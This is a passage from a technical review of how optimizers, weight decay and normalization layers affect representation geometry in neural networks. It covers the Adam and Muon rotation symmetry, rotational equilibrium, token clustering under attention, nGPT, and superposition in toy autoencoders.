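and W approaches (2I − J)/λ. For four classes and λ = 0.1, that limit is 10(2I − J), whose first row is (10, −10, −10, −10). The other rows have their 10 in the second, third and fourth positions. Any two rows have a dot product of zero, so their cosine is 0, whereas a simplex would have −1/3. The rows add up to (−20, −20, −20, −20).

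Subtracting the mean row, (−5, −5, −5, −5), turns the first row into (15, −5, −5, −5) and brings every cosine to −1/3. The even arrangement is still there, with a common shift added to it. The shift has no effect on the predictions, but its relative size grows with the number of classes. The general limit gives:

| Classes | Cosine between rows | Cosine after subtracting the mean row | Share of total squared length due to the shift |
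|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −0.33 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.60 | −0.11 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 96% |

Changing λ rescales the whole matrix but does not change any number in the table. Stronger decoupled decay does reduce Zhao and colleagues' measure, whose limit is (K − 2)²/λ², or 400 in the four-class example. The measure falls because the vectors get shorter and it is not normalized by the size of the weights.

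Coupled decay produces a different arrangement because sign descent then takes the sign of the sum of the gradient and λW. The diagonal entries of W equal a and the others equal −b. The gradient on a is K − 1 times as strong as the gradient on b, but at first sign descent increases both by η per step, as with decoupled decay. As the weights grow, the gradient weakens and the decay term strengthens. The decay term matches the weaker gradient first, so b stops growing while a continues to grow. The gradient and decay balance for both entries when a = (K − 1)b. For four classes, the first row is then proportional to (3, −1, −1, −1), and the rows together form a simplex with no shift.

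The sum of the rows thus grows early in training and shrinks later. A fixed learning rate leaves the entries oscillating around the balance point, so the theorem guarantees a limit of zero only for a suitable schedule of falling learning rates. (An overview table in the paper gives the outcomes for coupled and decoupled decay the other way round, but the theorem statements and proofs agree with the account here.)

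These theorems are about alignment between output vectors and class means. They show little about whether the class means spread out, since the analysis fixes those means in a simplex from the start. The theorems also cover only sign descent. In a small fully connected network, where the features could move, Zhao and colleagues saw Adam and AdamW follow smoother versions of the same two paths. They also tested the prediction in a sweep of about 3,900 training runs.

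### Steepest descent under different norms

The measures of step size that Bernstein and Newhouse match to these optimizers also affect how evenly each step covers different directions. Given a gradient matrix G, they write the choice of a step Δ as

minimize ⟨G, Δ⟩ + (s/2)‖Δ‖²,

where ⟨G, Δ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, s is a fixed constant and ‖Δ‖ is a norm, a measure of size. The first term is the expected change in the loss, and the second penalizes large steps. The best direction is the negative of the matrix T of size 1 that has the largest ⟨G, T⟩. For a gradient with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), three norms give three different answers:

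| Rule | Size of a step | Rows of T | Singular values of T | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Root of the sum of squared entries | (0.63, 0.32), (0.32, 0.63) | 0.95, 0.32 | 1.2 |
| Sign descent | Largest entry | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2, 0 | 1 |
| Muon, idealized | Largest singular value | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 |

Effective rank here is (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴. Muon spreads its step evenly over both directions, while sign descent puts its whole step into one. In the first section's diagonal example, the two methods agreed. Whether coordinate-wise rescaling flattens or steepens a spectrum therefore depends on how the gradient is oriented relative to the axes. Bernstein and Newhouse recommend choosing each layer's norm by its role, because an embedding matrix and an ordinary weight matrix can have the same shape but different roles.

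### A rotation that the loss cannot detect

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studies this dependence on axes in models that store a matrix as a product, W = UVᵀ. The columns of U and V correspond to k hidden coordinates. For any k-by-k rotation Q,

(UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ,

so rotating both factors leaves the model's predictions and loss unchanged. An optimizer respects the rotation if two runs, one starting from (U, V) and the other from (UQ, VQ), have the same product after every step.

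The gradients rotate along with the factors. If the gradient for U is G at the original starting point, it is GQ at the rotated one, so the update must also be multiplied by Q.

- Gradient descent passes because it only multiplies G by a constant. Momentum passes too, because it only adds up past gradients.
- Scalar-Adam, a variant that divides all entries by one shared number, passes because that number depends on the total squared gradient, which a rotation preserves.
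- Muon passes because rotating G changes only its right singular vectors. If G = PΣRᵀ, the update for GQ is PRᵀQ. The Newton–Schulz approximation passes exactly as well.
- Adam fails because it squares each entry separately, and squaring then rotating differs from rotating then squaring. The only rotations Adam respects are those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs.

In Singh's smallest example, U and V both equal (1, 0), so their product is 1, and the loss is half the square of the product. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent, Muon or Adam brings the product to 0.81. If both vectors start at (0.71, 0.71) instead, gradient descent and Muon again reach 0.81, but Adam moves both coordinates of each vector by the full 0.1 and reaches 0.74.

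Rotating the hidden coordinates also changes the rank of a sign-descent step. A 45-degree rotation changes the gradient in the table above to one with rows (0.71, 2.12) and (−0.71, 2.12). The signs are now (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so the effective rank of the step is 2 instead of 1. Rotation doesn't change the singular values of the gradient descent and Muon steps.

Adam can therefore create a privileged basis for feature directions where the architecture has none, though the symmetry argument alone does not show that it will. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, their distribution does not single out any hidden axis. A rotation-equivariant optimizer then cannot align features with the hidden axes more often than chance, provided that nothing else in the network singles out those axes.

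### The general form and the spectral schedule

Singh also characterizes every update rule that respects the rotation and uses only the current gradient. Such a rule must have the form

Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G,

where H is any function that turns the matrix GGᵀ into another matrix of the same size. One direction of the proof is immediate, since (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ. In the other direction, two gradients with the same GGᵀ must be rotations of each other, so fixing the update for one fixes it for the other. GGᵀ holds the dot products between the rows of G. A rule of this form can mix and rescale the rows on the basis of those dot products, but it cannot give one hidden coordinate special treatment. Singh credits the result to earlier work by Villar and colleagues on functions that respect symmetries.

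An optimizer that comes from a norm respects the rotation if rotating a matrix from the right never changes its norm, given a suitable rule for breaking ties. This holds for the norms behind gradient descent and Muon, but not for the largest-entry norm behind sign descent.

Two optimizers can both pass and still reach different solutions. When H acts on each eigenvalue of GGᵀ separately, the update keeps the gradient's singular vectors and replaces each singular value σ with h(σ). Singh calls h the spectral schedule. Gradient descent has h(σ) = ησ, so strong directions grow fastest, and an idealized Muon has h(σ) = η, so the update is the same size in all directions.

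Suppose a model has two independent directions with target strengths of 1 and 0.5, and both start at 0.000001. Under gradient descent, a direction with target s and current strength w grows at the rate 2ηw(s − w). By the time the stronger direction reaches 0.9, the weaker one is at about 0.003, less than 1 percent of its target. With Muon's schedule, the square roots of both strengths grow at the same constant rate, so the weaker direction reaches its target first. If training stops early, or if the strong directions are enough to fit the data, gradient descent leaves a matrix of lower effective rank than Muon does.

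### Nine optimizers on one reconstruction task

Singh tested nine optimizers on matrix sensing, which means reconstructing a hidden matrix from random weighted sums of its entries. The hidden matrix was 40 by 40 with rank 3. Singh used 462 sums for 1,600 entries, so infinitely many matrices fitted them all. Each optimizer trained U and V from very small random values, without weight decay, until the training loss was below 10⁻⁷. The recovery error in the table is the distance between the learned and hidden matrices, divided by the size of the hidden one. Effective rank is the entropy version.

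| Optimizer | Respects rotation | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 | 3.0 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 | 7.0 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 | 10.6 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 | 10.7 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 | 14.4 |

Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. Signum, which is signSGD with momentum, is a coordinate-wise method, as are Lion, RMSProp and Adafactor. All nine optimizers found matrices that fitted the measurements, but Adam's had an effective rank of 14 when a rank of 3 would have been enough.

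The split between the two groups is less general than the table suggests. Each row uses the learning rate with the lowest recovery error, which nobody could identify without knowing the hidden matrix. With the rate that fits the measurements in the fewest steps, Muon's error is 0.915, higher than that of any coordinate-wise method. With twice as many steps, signum recovered larger matrices almost perfectly, despite failing the rotation test. Shampoo, with one of its settings fixed, did worse than Adam at four of five larger sizes. Singh also built a method that respects rotations but flattens the spectrum, and its error was 0.61. Respecting rotations is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finding the low-rank solution. For the seven optimizers other than signum and Shampoo, average errors still fell into the predicted groups at every size up to 256 by 256.

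Muon's perfect score also depends on the hidden matrix having rank exactly 3. When Singh moved some of the matrix's energy (the sum of its squared singular values) into many weak directions, Muon lost its lead over gradient descent once those directions held about 4 percent of the energy. With 12 percent there, the errors were 0.55 for gradient descent, 0.58 for Muon and 0.69 for Adam.

### From Adam to scalar-Adam

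To find out which part of Adam causes the higher rank, Singh built a family of optimizers between Adam and scalar-Adam. They differ only in the denominator of the update, which is

(√v)^p · s̄^(1−p),

where √v is Adam's separate scale for each entry and s̄ is one scale for all of them (leaving out the small stabilizing constants). Setting p = 1 gives Adam, and p = 0 gives scalar-Adam. As p fell from 1 to 0, the recovery error dropped steadily from 0.570 to 0.201 and the effective rank from 14.5 to 5.4. The same trend appeared at four of the five fixed learning rates, but not at the largest. Scalar-Adam paid for its lower rank in speed, needing about eight times as many steps as Adam.

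Lowering p both makes the step sizes more equal and restores the rotation symmetry. To separate these effects, Singh tried a version with one scale per row of each factor, which preserves the rotation symmetry but still treats rows differently. Its error was 0.461 and its effective rank was 9.0, closing about 30 percent of the gap in error and 60 percent of the gap in rank. Singh attributes the 30 percent to the broken symmetry, but this attribution is uncertain because sharing a scale within each row also makes the step sizes more equal.

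Another of Singh's experiments suggests that Adam's dependence on the axes is a poor explanation for its errors on this task. Rotating the starting point changed Adam's final matrix by a third of its size on average, but did not systematically raise or lower the recovery error. A random starting point has no preferred axes, so no rotation of it can be better than another on average. The more likely cause is that Adam enlarges small gradients, which weakens gradient descent's tendency to fit strong directions first.

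The gap between the solutions also appears on real data. Singh used the optimizers to fill in missing entries in four hyperspectral images, which record up to about 200 wavelengths per pixel. As the learning rate fell, scalar-Adam's matrix came within 0.1 percent of gradient descent's. Adam's stayed 5 to 18 percent away, so large steps don't explain the difference. At the smallest of these learning rates, Adam's effective rank was higher than gradient descent's on three images and lower on the fourth. Neither method was consistently better at predicting the missing entries.

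### Rotated twins in attention heads

Transformers contain the same symmetry. An attention head sets how strongly one position in a text draws on another by comparing a query, W_Q x, with a key, W_K y, where x and y are the activation vectors at the two positions. This comparison depends on the weights only through the product W_QᵀW_K, so rotating queries and keys together leaves it unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two networks in each pair started out computing the same function and saw the same data in the same order, but one had its queries and keys rotated.

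Under Adam, the twins separated at the first step. Their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair in which one copy had received a tiny random disturbance. By the end of training, their W_QᵀW_K matrices differed by 56 percent. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, the twins stayed together up to rounding error. Muon's twins drifted apart later, but so did its control pair, which suggests numerical error rather than a broken symmetry.

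Although the weights of twins trained with Adam differed by 56 percent, their accuracy on unseen sums differed by at most 0.23 percentage points. Singh also averaged the weights of twins trained on text, after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. The averaged network's loss was 0.052 higher than the twins' own, compared with 1.72 higher for networks with unrelated starting weights. When the twins were copies of GPT-2 small, an already trained language model, and were fine-tuned with Adam, averaging them did not increase the loss.

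The effective rank of the learned change in W_QᵀW_K partly followed the pattern from matrix sensing. After 1,500 steps it was 12.3 for SGD, 14.2 for scalar-Adam, 17.1 for Adam and 17.8 for Muon. But Adam and Muon had not yet fitted the training data as closely as the other two. When Singh compared all four at the same training loss, Adam was at 17.3 and Muon had fallen to 14.3, about the same as scalar-Adam. Comparing them only after a fixed number of steps would have suggested that Muon used the most directions, which was not true at equal loss.

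The symmetry is exact only if nothing between the two matrices acts on coordinates one at a time. A ReLU between them breaks the symmetry, and Singh left out biases and the normalization of queries and keys to preserve it in the attention experiments. The matrix experiments also omit weight decay. Adding it would not change which optimizers preserve the symmetry, because rotating the weights leaves their total squared length unchanged, but it would push the weights toward low rank. AdamW with weight decay could therefore produce a different spectrum from the one Adam produced here.

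## Normalization layers: theory and tests

Most of the theory so far leaves out normalization layers, although nearly every modern network has them. These layers rescale activations, which can change the geometry directly, and they alter the effect of weight decay on the weights before them. In this section, spread means the cosines between vectors. Depending on the result, the vectors are class means, activations of different inputs, the tokens of one text, or rows of a weight matrix.

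### Activations on a sphere

Before any learned rescaling, RMSNorm divides each activation vector by a positive number, which places it on a sphere of radius √m without changing its direction. This step therefore leaves every cosine measured from the origin unchanged, and vectors that lie in a narrow cone stay in it.

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, which removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1). The results lie on a sphere with one dimension fewer, and the angles between vectors can change a lot. For example, (5, 4, 3) and (3, 4, 5) have a cosine of 0.92. RMSNorm preserves this cosine, but LayerNorm turns the vectors into (1.22, 0, −1.22) and (−1.22, 0, 1.22), which are opposites. However, if all vectors share a large value in one coordinate out of 1,000, subtracting the mean removes only a thousandth of that offset's squared length.

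The learned scale can change the angles again. With factors of 2 and 1 for two coordinates, the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. This scaling stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, so unlike dividing by the length, its effect depends on a vector's direction relative to those axes.

### Weight decay as a speed of rotation

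When batch normalization follows a neuron, doubling the neuron's incoming weights doubles its output on every example, and the normalization divides that factor out. The network's predictions therefore depend on the direction of the weight vector but not its length. With an L2 penalty on these weights, the loss has no minimum, because shrinking them always lowers the penalty and never changes the predictions. Theorems about the minimum of a penalized loss therefore do not apply to these weights.

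Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, work out what decay does instead. Since the loss is flat along w, the gradient g is perpendicular to w, and every gradient step makes w longer. Decay makes it shorter. Under plain SGD, the squared length after one step is

(1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

The length settles where the growth, η²‖g‖², equals the shrinkage, which is about 2ηλ‖w‖². At that point η‖g‖/‖w‖ equals √(2ηλ). This ratio of step length to vector length is also, for small steps, the angle in radians through which w turns. It does not depend on the size of the gradient. Kosson and colleagues call this state rotational equilibrium. They derive the corresponding rates for other optimizers by assuming that gradients are mostly noise:

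| Optimizer | Rotation per step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | √(2ηλ) | 0.57° for η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 |
| SGD with momentum β | √(2ηλ/(1 + β)) | 0.42° for the same values and β = 0.9 |
| AdamW | √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) | 0.19° for η = 0.001, λ = 0.1, β₁ = 0.9 |
| Adam with an L2 penalty | Proportional to the cube root of η²λ/G, where G is the gradient's size at unit weight length | Half as fast if G is eight times as large |

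Here β₁ is the fraction of Adam's running gradient average that carries over to the next step. AdamW turns all such weight vectors at the same rate, whereas coupled decay turns those with large gradients more slowly. When Kosson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, average rotation differed between layers by a factor of about 30 under Adam with an L2 penalty, but was similar across layers under AdamW. AdamW was about half a percentage point more accurate, and forcing the layers to rotate evenly in the L2 version roughly closed that gap.

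The predictions held well in a ResNet-50 trained with SGD and momentum, and in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained with AdamW. The GPT-2 model had an extra step that normalizes each neuron's weights, because ordinary transformers are only partly insensitive to weight length. LayerNorm, for example, can cancel a common rescaling of a whole layer but not a rescaling of one neuron. Under AdamW, the squared weight length approaches its equilibrium value over about 1/(2ηλ) steps, or 5,000 steps for the values in the table, so a run with very weak decay may end before reaching it.

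Kosson and colleagues then removed weight decay, held each weight vector's length fixed, and controlled its rotation directly. GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.18 on OpenWebText both with this method and with weight decay, compared with 3.21 when they only switched decay off. So most of the benefit of decay in these networks seems to come from the rotation rather than from small weights.

The speed at which weight vectors rotate does not determine the angles between them, because two vectors that turn together keep the same cosine at any speed. The formula does show how long a direction can persist by chance. If the gradients were pure noise, each step would multiply a vector's expected cosine with its starting direction by cos √(2ηλ), or about 1 − ηλ. With the SGD values in the table, the expected cosine would fall to 0.37 after 20,000 steps. Stronger decay therefore erases the random starting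 directions sooner. Where the vectors go afterwards depends on the part of the gradient that is not noise. Kosson and colleagues tracked how far each vector turned, but not the angles between neurons.

### A bound for batch-normalized classifiers

Weight decay can still limit activation lengths at the end of a network when batch normalization comes just before the output layer. If the normalization layer has a learned scale γ and no learned shift, coordinate k of its output has mean zero and mean square γ_k² over the training set. The average squared length of these activations is then exactly ‖γ‖², so decay on γ creates a penalty similar to the one on activations in the free-feature models.

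Pan and Cao use this to bound the angles. They assume at least three equally common classes, no fewer dimensions than classes, no bias terms, and decay only on γ and the output matrix, with λ below 1/√K. If the penalized loss is within a small ε of its minimum, then for most pairs of classes the average cosine between their examples is at most

−1/(K−1) + an error of order (K/λ)^(cK) · ε^(1/6),

where c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Increasing λ tenfold divides the first factor in the error by 10^(cK). This is consistent with the earlier result that decay does not change the angles at the exact minimum, because there ε is zero and so is the error. A larger λ only tightens the limit on how far a nearly optimal network can stray from a simplex.

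Pan and Cao tested the prediction using the pair of classes with the highest cosine. This is a better test than the average over all pairs, which can hide an uneven arrangement. On synthetic data with four classes, small networks with batch normalization moved closer to a simplex as decay increased. Without batch normalization, increasing decay had an erratic or opposite effect. In another synthetic experiment, Pan and Cao fixed γ by hand, and smaller values usually gave a stronger collapse, as expected from the argument about lengths.

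On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sizes of the VGG image classifier mostly followed the same pattern. On ImageNet32, a set of small photographs in 1,000 classes, a ResNet followed the prediction, but in the VGG networks stronger weight decay raised the cosines between different classes as well as those within a class. Pan and Cao conclude that with many classes the course of optimization matters more than their bound. This is plausible because the factor (K/λ)^(cK) grows so fast with K that the bound soon rules out almost nothing.

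### More classes than dimensions

No simplex exists when there are more than m + 1 classes in m dimensions. For this case, Jiang and colleagues propose a target called a softmax code. It arranges K unit vectors to maximize the smallest distance from any vector to the convex hull of the others (the region formed by all their weighted averages). In two dimensions, the vectors are spaced at equal angles around a circle, and with at most m + 1 classes, the softmax code is the simplex. For six classes in three dimensions, one softmax code has vectors pointing in both directions along each axis, so it suits a classifier but has a coherence of 1.

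Their theorem requires the activations and output vectors to have length one and the temperature τ, which divides the scores before the softmax, to be close to zero. Scores on the unit sphere range only from −1 to 1, so without a small τ the softmax could not put nearly all the probability on one class. As τ shrinks, the loss depends increasingly on the example with the smallest lead over a wrong class, so training mainly widens that lead. When Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with 100 classes in ten dimensions, the output vectors approached a softmax code at small temperatures but not at larger ones, although they lay on the sphere throughout.

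One experiment compared the sphere constraint with weight decay by training a ResNet18 on 30 CIFAR-100 classes with only two dimensions in the last layer. With the constraint, the class means spread evenly around the circle, 12 degrees apart, and the output vectors matched them. With weight decay, the class means had unequal lengths and uneven angles. Each output vector still pointed the same way as its class mean, but the ratio of the two lengths varied from class to class. The free-feature model showed the same contrast, so a lack of network capacity does not explain it. The comparison is visual and covers only two dimensions, far from the conditions in a language model.

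A softmax code does not determine which class takes which position. Jiang and colleagues trained a network on cars, trucks, cats and dogs with a two-dimensional last layer, in which the best arrangement of four classes is a square. Cats and dogs took neighbouring corners in all five runs. When they were fixed at opposite corners, test accuracy was 89.95 percent, compared with 91.90 and 92.13 percent for the other two layouts. With six classes, separating the similar pairs reduced accuracy by up to 5.6 percentage points. The constraint thus spaces the classes evenly, and similarity in the data determines which ones are neighbours.

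### Repulsion in random networks with batch normalization

Before any training, batch normalization can push apart the activations of different examples in the same batch. *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks* (Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach, 2021) studies stacks of random linear layers, each followed by batch normalization without the mean subtraction.

The mechanism is easiest to see with two examples of equal length and cosine c. A random layer gives each neuron a shared response a, which is the same for both examples, and a difference b, so that the outputs are a + b and a − b. If c is high, a is usually much larger than b. But some neurons happen to have a small a, and dividing each neuron's outputs by their root mean square enlarges b there. In a very wide layer, averaging over all neurons gives a new cosine of

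(√(1 + c) − √(1 − c)) / (√(1 + c) + √(1 − c)).

A cosine of 0.8 falls to 0.5 after one layer, then to 0.27, 0.14 and 0.07. Random linear layers without normalization do the opposite, and all examples come to point along the same line as depth grows.

For larger batches, Daneshmand and colleagues measure the distance between the table of dot products for the whole batch and that of a perfectly orthogonal batch. After ℓ layers of width d, with n examples, its expected value is at most

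2(1 − 2α/3)^ℓ + 3n/(α√d),

where α is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the activation matrix in every layer. The first term vanishes with depth and the second shrinks with width. In their simulations, the distance fell exponentially for about 20 layers and then levelled off at a value that scaled with width to the power −0.46, close to the predicted −0.5.

The bound is loose. For ten examples, it rules nothing out until the layers are more than 10,000 neurons wide, because its scaling of the activations forces α to be at most 1/√n and even a batch whose vectors all coincide has a distance below 1. The proof also requires linear activations, and Daneshmand and colleagues only conjecture a similar result for nonlinear ones. Training can then undo part of this spread, because within-class collapse brings examples of the same class back together.

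### Attraction between tokens

In transformers, theory predicts that the vectors of different tokens in the same text attract each other. A self-attention layer adds to each token's vector a weighted average of all the tokens' value vectors, with larger weights for tokens that match it better. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) extends a model by Geshkovski and colleagues that tracks only the directions of the token vectors. The model treats depth as continuous time t and sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity. The weight between two tokens is then proportional to e^(β cos θ), where θ is the angle between their vectors and β sets how strongly attention favours close matches.

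Every token in this model moves along the sphere toward the weighted average of all the tokens. For normalization schemes that keep the tokens on the sphere, Karagodin and colleagues prove that tokens with random starting points almost surely end in a single cluster. Most large language models instead use Pre-LN, which normalizes only the copy of the vector that enters each block. For Pre-LN, the theorem guarantees a single cluster if the text has fewer than e^β tokens, which is at most 148 tokens for β = 5.

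Normalization changes how fast tokens cluster. Post-LN, the original transformer design, normalizes the token's vector after every addition. If the tokens start perpendicular and every pair has the same cosine γ at depth t, the gap 1 − γ eventually shrinks like e^(−2t), so each further unit of depth divides it by about 7.4. Under Pre-LN, the unnormalized vector grows longer as the tokens align, and an addition of the same size turns a longer vector less. The gap then shrinks like 1/t², so doubling the depth divides it by only four. Post-LN also collapsed the tokens faster than Pre-LN in simulations with random weights instead of identity matrices.

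The attraction comes from attention, since *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) derives clustering in a model without layer normalization. It also depends on the value matrix. If that matrix were minus the identity, each token would move away from the weighted average instead. The model omits the different matrices that a real network learns in each layer and the nonlinear layers between them. Even within the theory, full collapse may take a long time. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, describes long intermediate stages in which the tokens form several clusters before the clusters merge.

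Some evidence from trained models is consistent with attention pulling vectors toward each other. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) finds that the Pythia family of transformers is significantly more anisotropic than state-space models, which carry information through a text in a running state instead of using attention. The two architectures also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

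The repulsion and attraction results do not conflict. In batch normalization, the examples in a batch affect one another because they share statistics. LayerNorm and RMSNorm normalize each token separately, so tokens interact only through attention. Neither result concerns feature directions. If every token in a text strongly expresses the same feature, the token vectors will point in nearly the same direction, even if that feature's direction is perpendicular to all others.

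### nGPT

nGPT, the normalized transformer, applies the sphere constraint to almost the whole network. After every training step, Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, rescale the token embeddings and the vectors that make up the weight matrices to length one. Activations stay on the sphere too. Each block proposes a point on it, and the token's vector moves part of the way there before returning to length one. Learned scaling factors restore the range that the scores lose, and there is no weight decay on the normalized vectors.

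In Kosson and colleagues' terms, nGPT's learning rate sets the speed of rotation without decay first having to balance growth. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) also caps the rotation of most weight vectors at one degree per step. For comparison, the AdamW formula gives about 0.2 degrees per step at the peak learning rate of the paper's largest conventional model.

Loshchilov and colleagues inspected models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and found that nGPT's token embeddings formed clusters instead of spreading evenly over the sphere. They suggest that the clusters may reflect patterns in language. The embeddings of the ordinary GPT models had higher dot products, but their lengths also varied, so the comparison depends on length as well as angle.

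The singular-value spectra give clearer evidence of an effect on spread. GPT's attention matrices had much higher condition numbers (the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest) than nGPT's. Rescaling GPT's weight vectors to length one after training narrowed the gap but did not close it, so unequal lengths were only part of the cause. nGPT's attention matrices are therefore spread more evenly across their available directions. The constraint on length may not be the only reason, because nGPT also changes how each block updates the activations.

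Karagodin and colleagues' model predicts that nGPT will not prevent tokens from clustering. If the fraction of the way that each block moves a token stays constant with depth, the gap between tokens closes exponentially, as it does under Post-LN. A fraction that falls with depth can slow this down, and nGPT learns a separate value for each layer. (One remark in the paper groups nGPT with the slower schemes, but its derivation and simulations agree with the account here.)

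nGPT's main advantage so far is training speed. The 2024 models needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than GPT for the same accuracy, depending on the length of the text. In the 2026 experiments, a model with 30 billion parameters matched the loss of its conventional counterpart with about half as many tokens. Those experiments changed the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the architecture together, and they compared losses rather than the arrangement of vectors. Faster training is therefore not evidence of better-separated features, and testing the proposal that nGPT promotes superposition requires models whose features are known.

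## Experiments on small autoencoders with known features

Researchers can choose the features themselves instead of measuring stand-ins for unknown ones. They generate data from these features and train a small autoencoder, a network that must reproduce its input after compressing it into fewer dimensions than there are features. Each feature's direction is then one column of a weight matrix, so researchers can directly measure its length and its overlap with every other feature. In this section, spread means how many features have vectors of appreciable length and how much those vectors overlap, measured from the origin.

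### Repulsion and polytopes

The standard model comes from Elhage and colleagues. Its input x has n numbers, one for the strength of each feature, and its hidden layer has m dimensions:

h = Wx, output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The same matrix encodes and decodes, so it is clear which direction belongs to each feature. In the basic version, the features are independent. Each is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared difference between input and output.

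The forces on the vectors are easiest to see when only feature i is active, at strength 1. If w_i is column i of W and all features matter equally, the error is

(1 − ReLU(‖w_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_(j≠i) ReLU(w_j·w_i + b_j)².

The first term is smallest when the vector's length is about one. The second adds up the false signals on inactive features, which pushes vectors apart. But once w_j·w_i + b_j falls below zero, ReLU removes the false signal, so those two vectors no longer repel each other.

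Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem, which asks how electric charges on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. Their trained models contained several of its solutions:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
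| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Mixed |

The first three are simplex ETFs. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features split into small, mutually perpendicular groups with shapes like these. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) derives a general version of this pattern. If the features use up all the available dimensions, they must divide into separate subspaces, and the vectors in each subspace form a tight frame, meaning that their nonzero singular values are all equal.

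Sparsity determines how tightly the features pack. In one example, a network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When all the features were usually present, it represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four features as two opposite pairs, and when each was absent 90 percent of the time, it represented all five as a pentagon.

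These arrangements work only while few features are active at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the triangle. When one feature is active, the other two receive a signal of −0.5, which ReLU removes, so the reconstruction is perfect. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

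The arrangements also depend on the loss. An opposite pair has the worst possible coherence, but it causes no error in this model when only one of its features is active. A different toy model with a quadratic loss, which Shi and colleagues also review, favours one large block of overlapping features instead of small polytopes. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the polytopes are at least partly specific to their model.

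### Weight decay and the number of features kept

Liu and colleagues used nearly the same autoencoder to test weight decay. Their features differ in how often they occur, with the frequency of the i-th feature proportional to 1/i^α. Setting α to 0 makes all features equally common, and setting it to 1 resembles the frequencies of words. They also modified AdamW so that the decay setting γ could be negative. In addition to the usual Adam step, each update changes w_i as follows:

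- γ ≥ 0: w_i ← w_i − ηγw_i
- γ < 0: w_i ← w_i + η|γ|(1/‖w_i‖ − 1)w_i

The first rule is ordinary decoupled decay. The second pulls every vector's length toward one, whereas simply reversing the first would lengthen every vector without limit. With a learning rate of 0.01 and γ = −1, a vector of length 0.2 grows by 0.008 per step, while one of length 1.5 shrinks by 0.005. Neither rule changes angles directly.

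Liu and colleagues' main sweep covered 1,020 combinations of settings with 1,000 features: ten values of γ from −1 to 1, six widths from 10 to 100, and 17 values of α from 0 to 2. Each example had one active feature on average. Most vectors ended with lengths near 0 or 1, so they counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 0.5.

With negative decay, the networks represented nearly all 1,000 features, even when they had far fewer dimensions. With positive decay, the count fell toward the number of dimensions, and rare features disappeared first. A plausible reason is that decay shrinks every vector by the same fraction, while representing a rare feature reduces average error only slightly.

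A decay of about 0.5 came closest to an arrangement without superposition, in which the m most common features have perpendicular unit vectors and all others have length zero. Weaker decay could leave some superposition, while stronger decay also removed features that would have fitted without overlap.

Positive decay therefore reduces overlap by reducing the number of vectors. In 100 dimensions, 100 vectors can all be perpendicular, but 1,000 unit vectors must have an average squared overlap of at least 0.0090, the square of the Welch bound. Models that removed features had higher loss than models of the same width with stronger superposition.

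In the packed models, the vectors for common features were better separated than those for rarer ones. Common features had lengths slightly above one, and their average squared overlap was close to the squared Welch bound. At width m, this group contained about m²/2 features (about 50 at a width of 10), or all 1,000 if m²/2 was larger than that. Rarer features had lengths slightly below one, and in some models their average squared overlap was close to 1, so they lay almost on a single line. A feature can therefore count as represented because of its length even though its direction barely differs from its neighbours'.

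Random directions come almost as close to the bound (0.0100 in 100 dimensions), so a better test is how much the absolute overlaps vary, which Liu and colleagues also measured. These overlaps are all equal in a set that meets the bound. The overlaps among common features usually varied much less than those among random vectors, especially when the features had similar frequencies. When frequencies were very unequal, they could vary more, probably because the most common features took up more room.

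### Packing without negative decay

The sweep's ten evenly spaced settings from −1 to 1 skip zero, so it does not show what happens without decay. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied that case with ordinary Adam in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. In their main experiment, 10,000 equally common features were each active in about 1 of every 200 examples, so an average of 50 were active per example.

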